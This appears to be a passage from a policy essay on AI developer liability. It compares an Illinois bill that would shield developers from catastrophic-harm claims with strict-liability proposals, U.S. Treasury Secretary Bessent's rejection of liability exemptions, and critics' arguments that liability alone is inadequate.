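Some developers have asked for less liability. Wright (2026), in *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*, reports that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill to protect developers from claims over "critical harms", including the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would protect a developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It was introduced in February 2026 and is separate from the safety law that Illinois later enacted.

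The ARCH Act would impose strict liability at about the same level of harm at which the Illinois bill would remove liability for negligence. A supporter of the Illinois bill could argue that fear of a ruinous judgment after an honest mistake might delay useful models. Removing liability would also reduce deterrence only slightly for a developer that could not pay for a catastrophe anyway, though more for a company worth $1.75 trillion.

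The Illinois bill's exception for recklessness creates another problem, because recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk. A developer that never investigated a danger might keep its protection, while one that investigated and then released the model anyway might lose it. The Price-Anderson Act also limits liability, but it requires nuclear operators to buy insurance and satisfy a safety regulator, whereas an AI developer could qualify for protection under the Illinois bill by publishing two documents.

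The RISE Act, a 2025 federal bill, is narrower. It concerns errors that arise when professionals use AI to serve clients. The text on congress.wiki would give developers conditional immunity but preserve state claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation.

The Trump administration has rejected liability exemptions for AI labs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on September 15, 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). A week later, Pringle (2026) reported that Bessent had also refused to let the government serve as a "liability shield" (*If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*).

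The waiver that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had requested a few days before the hearing was a narrow exemption from antitrust law that would let leading developers discuss safety standards and slow down together. He was not asking for protection from victims' claims. Wright reports that President Trump flatly rejected the essay in which Amodei made the request, and that Bessent saw such a waiver as a step toward letting companies write their own rules. Bessent's concern is reasonable, since companies could use the same discussions to agree on weak standards. But without some way to coordinate, each developer still has to worry that a competitor will launch first.

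According to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), Bessent and David Sacks, a presidential adviser on technology, think existing liability law would work better than new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak, partly because few precedents settle whether the developer or the user should pay for what an agent does. The remedy under existing law would also usually be compensatory damages after the harm. In October the administration's AI task force ordered companies to disclose incidents immediately but did not specify the consequences of failing to do so.

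Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push for liability at a Senate hearing on September 30. Roll Call's account shows less agreement. Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability, while Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst emphasized the need to keep up with China.

Concern about China is more relevant to which safeguards the law should require than to how it should enforce them. In the hypothetical release, omitting the safeguard causes about $8 billion more in expected harm than the developer gains. The law should require the safeguard unless a four-month lead over China would be worth more than that to the rest of the country. If the lead would be worth less, a penalty too small to deter the developer from omitting the safeguard would benefit only the developer.

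Other critics doubt that liability works well by itself. Ramakrishnan (2026) calls it "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", because society depends heavily on developers to discover the dangers of their own models. Ramakrishnan wants government institutions or neutral experts to make sure developers investigate those dangers properly. The state laws' reporting duties are a modest step in that direction.
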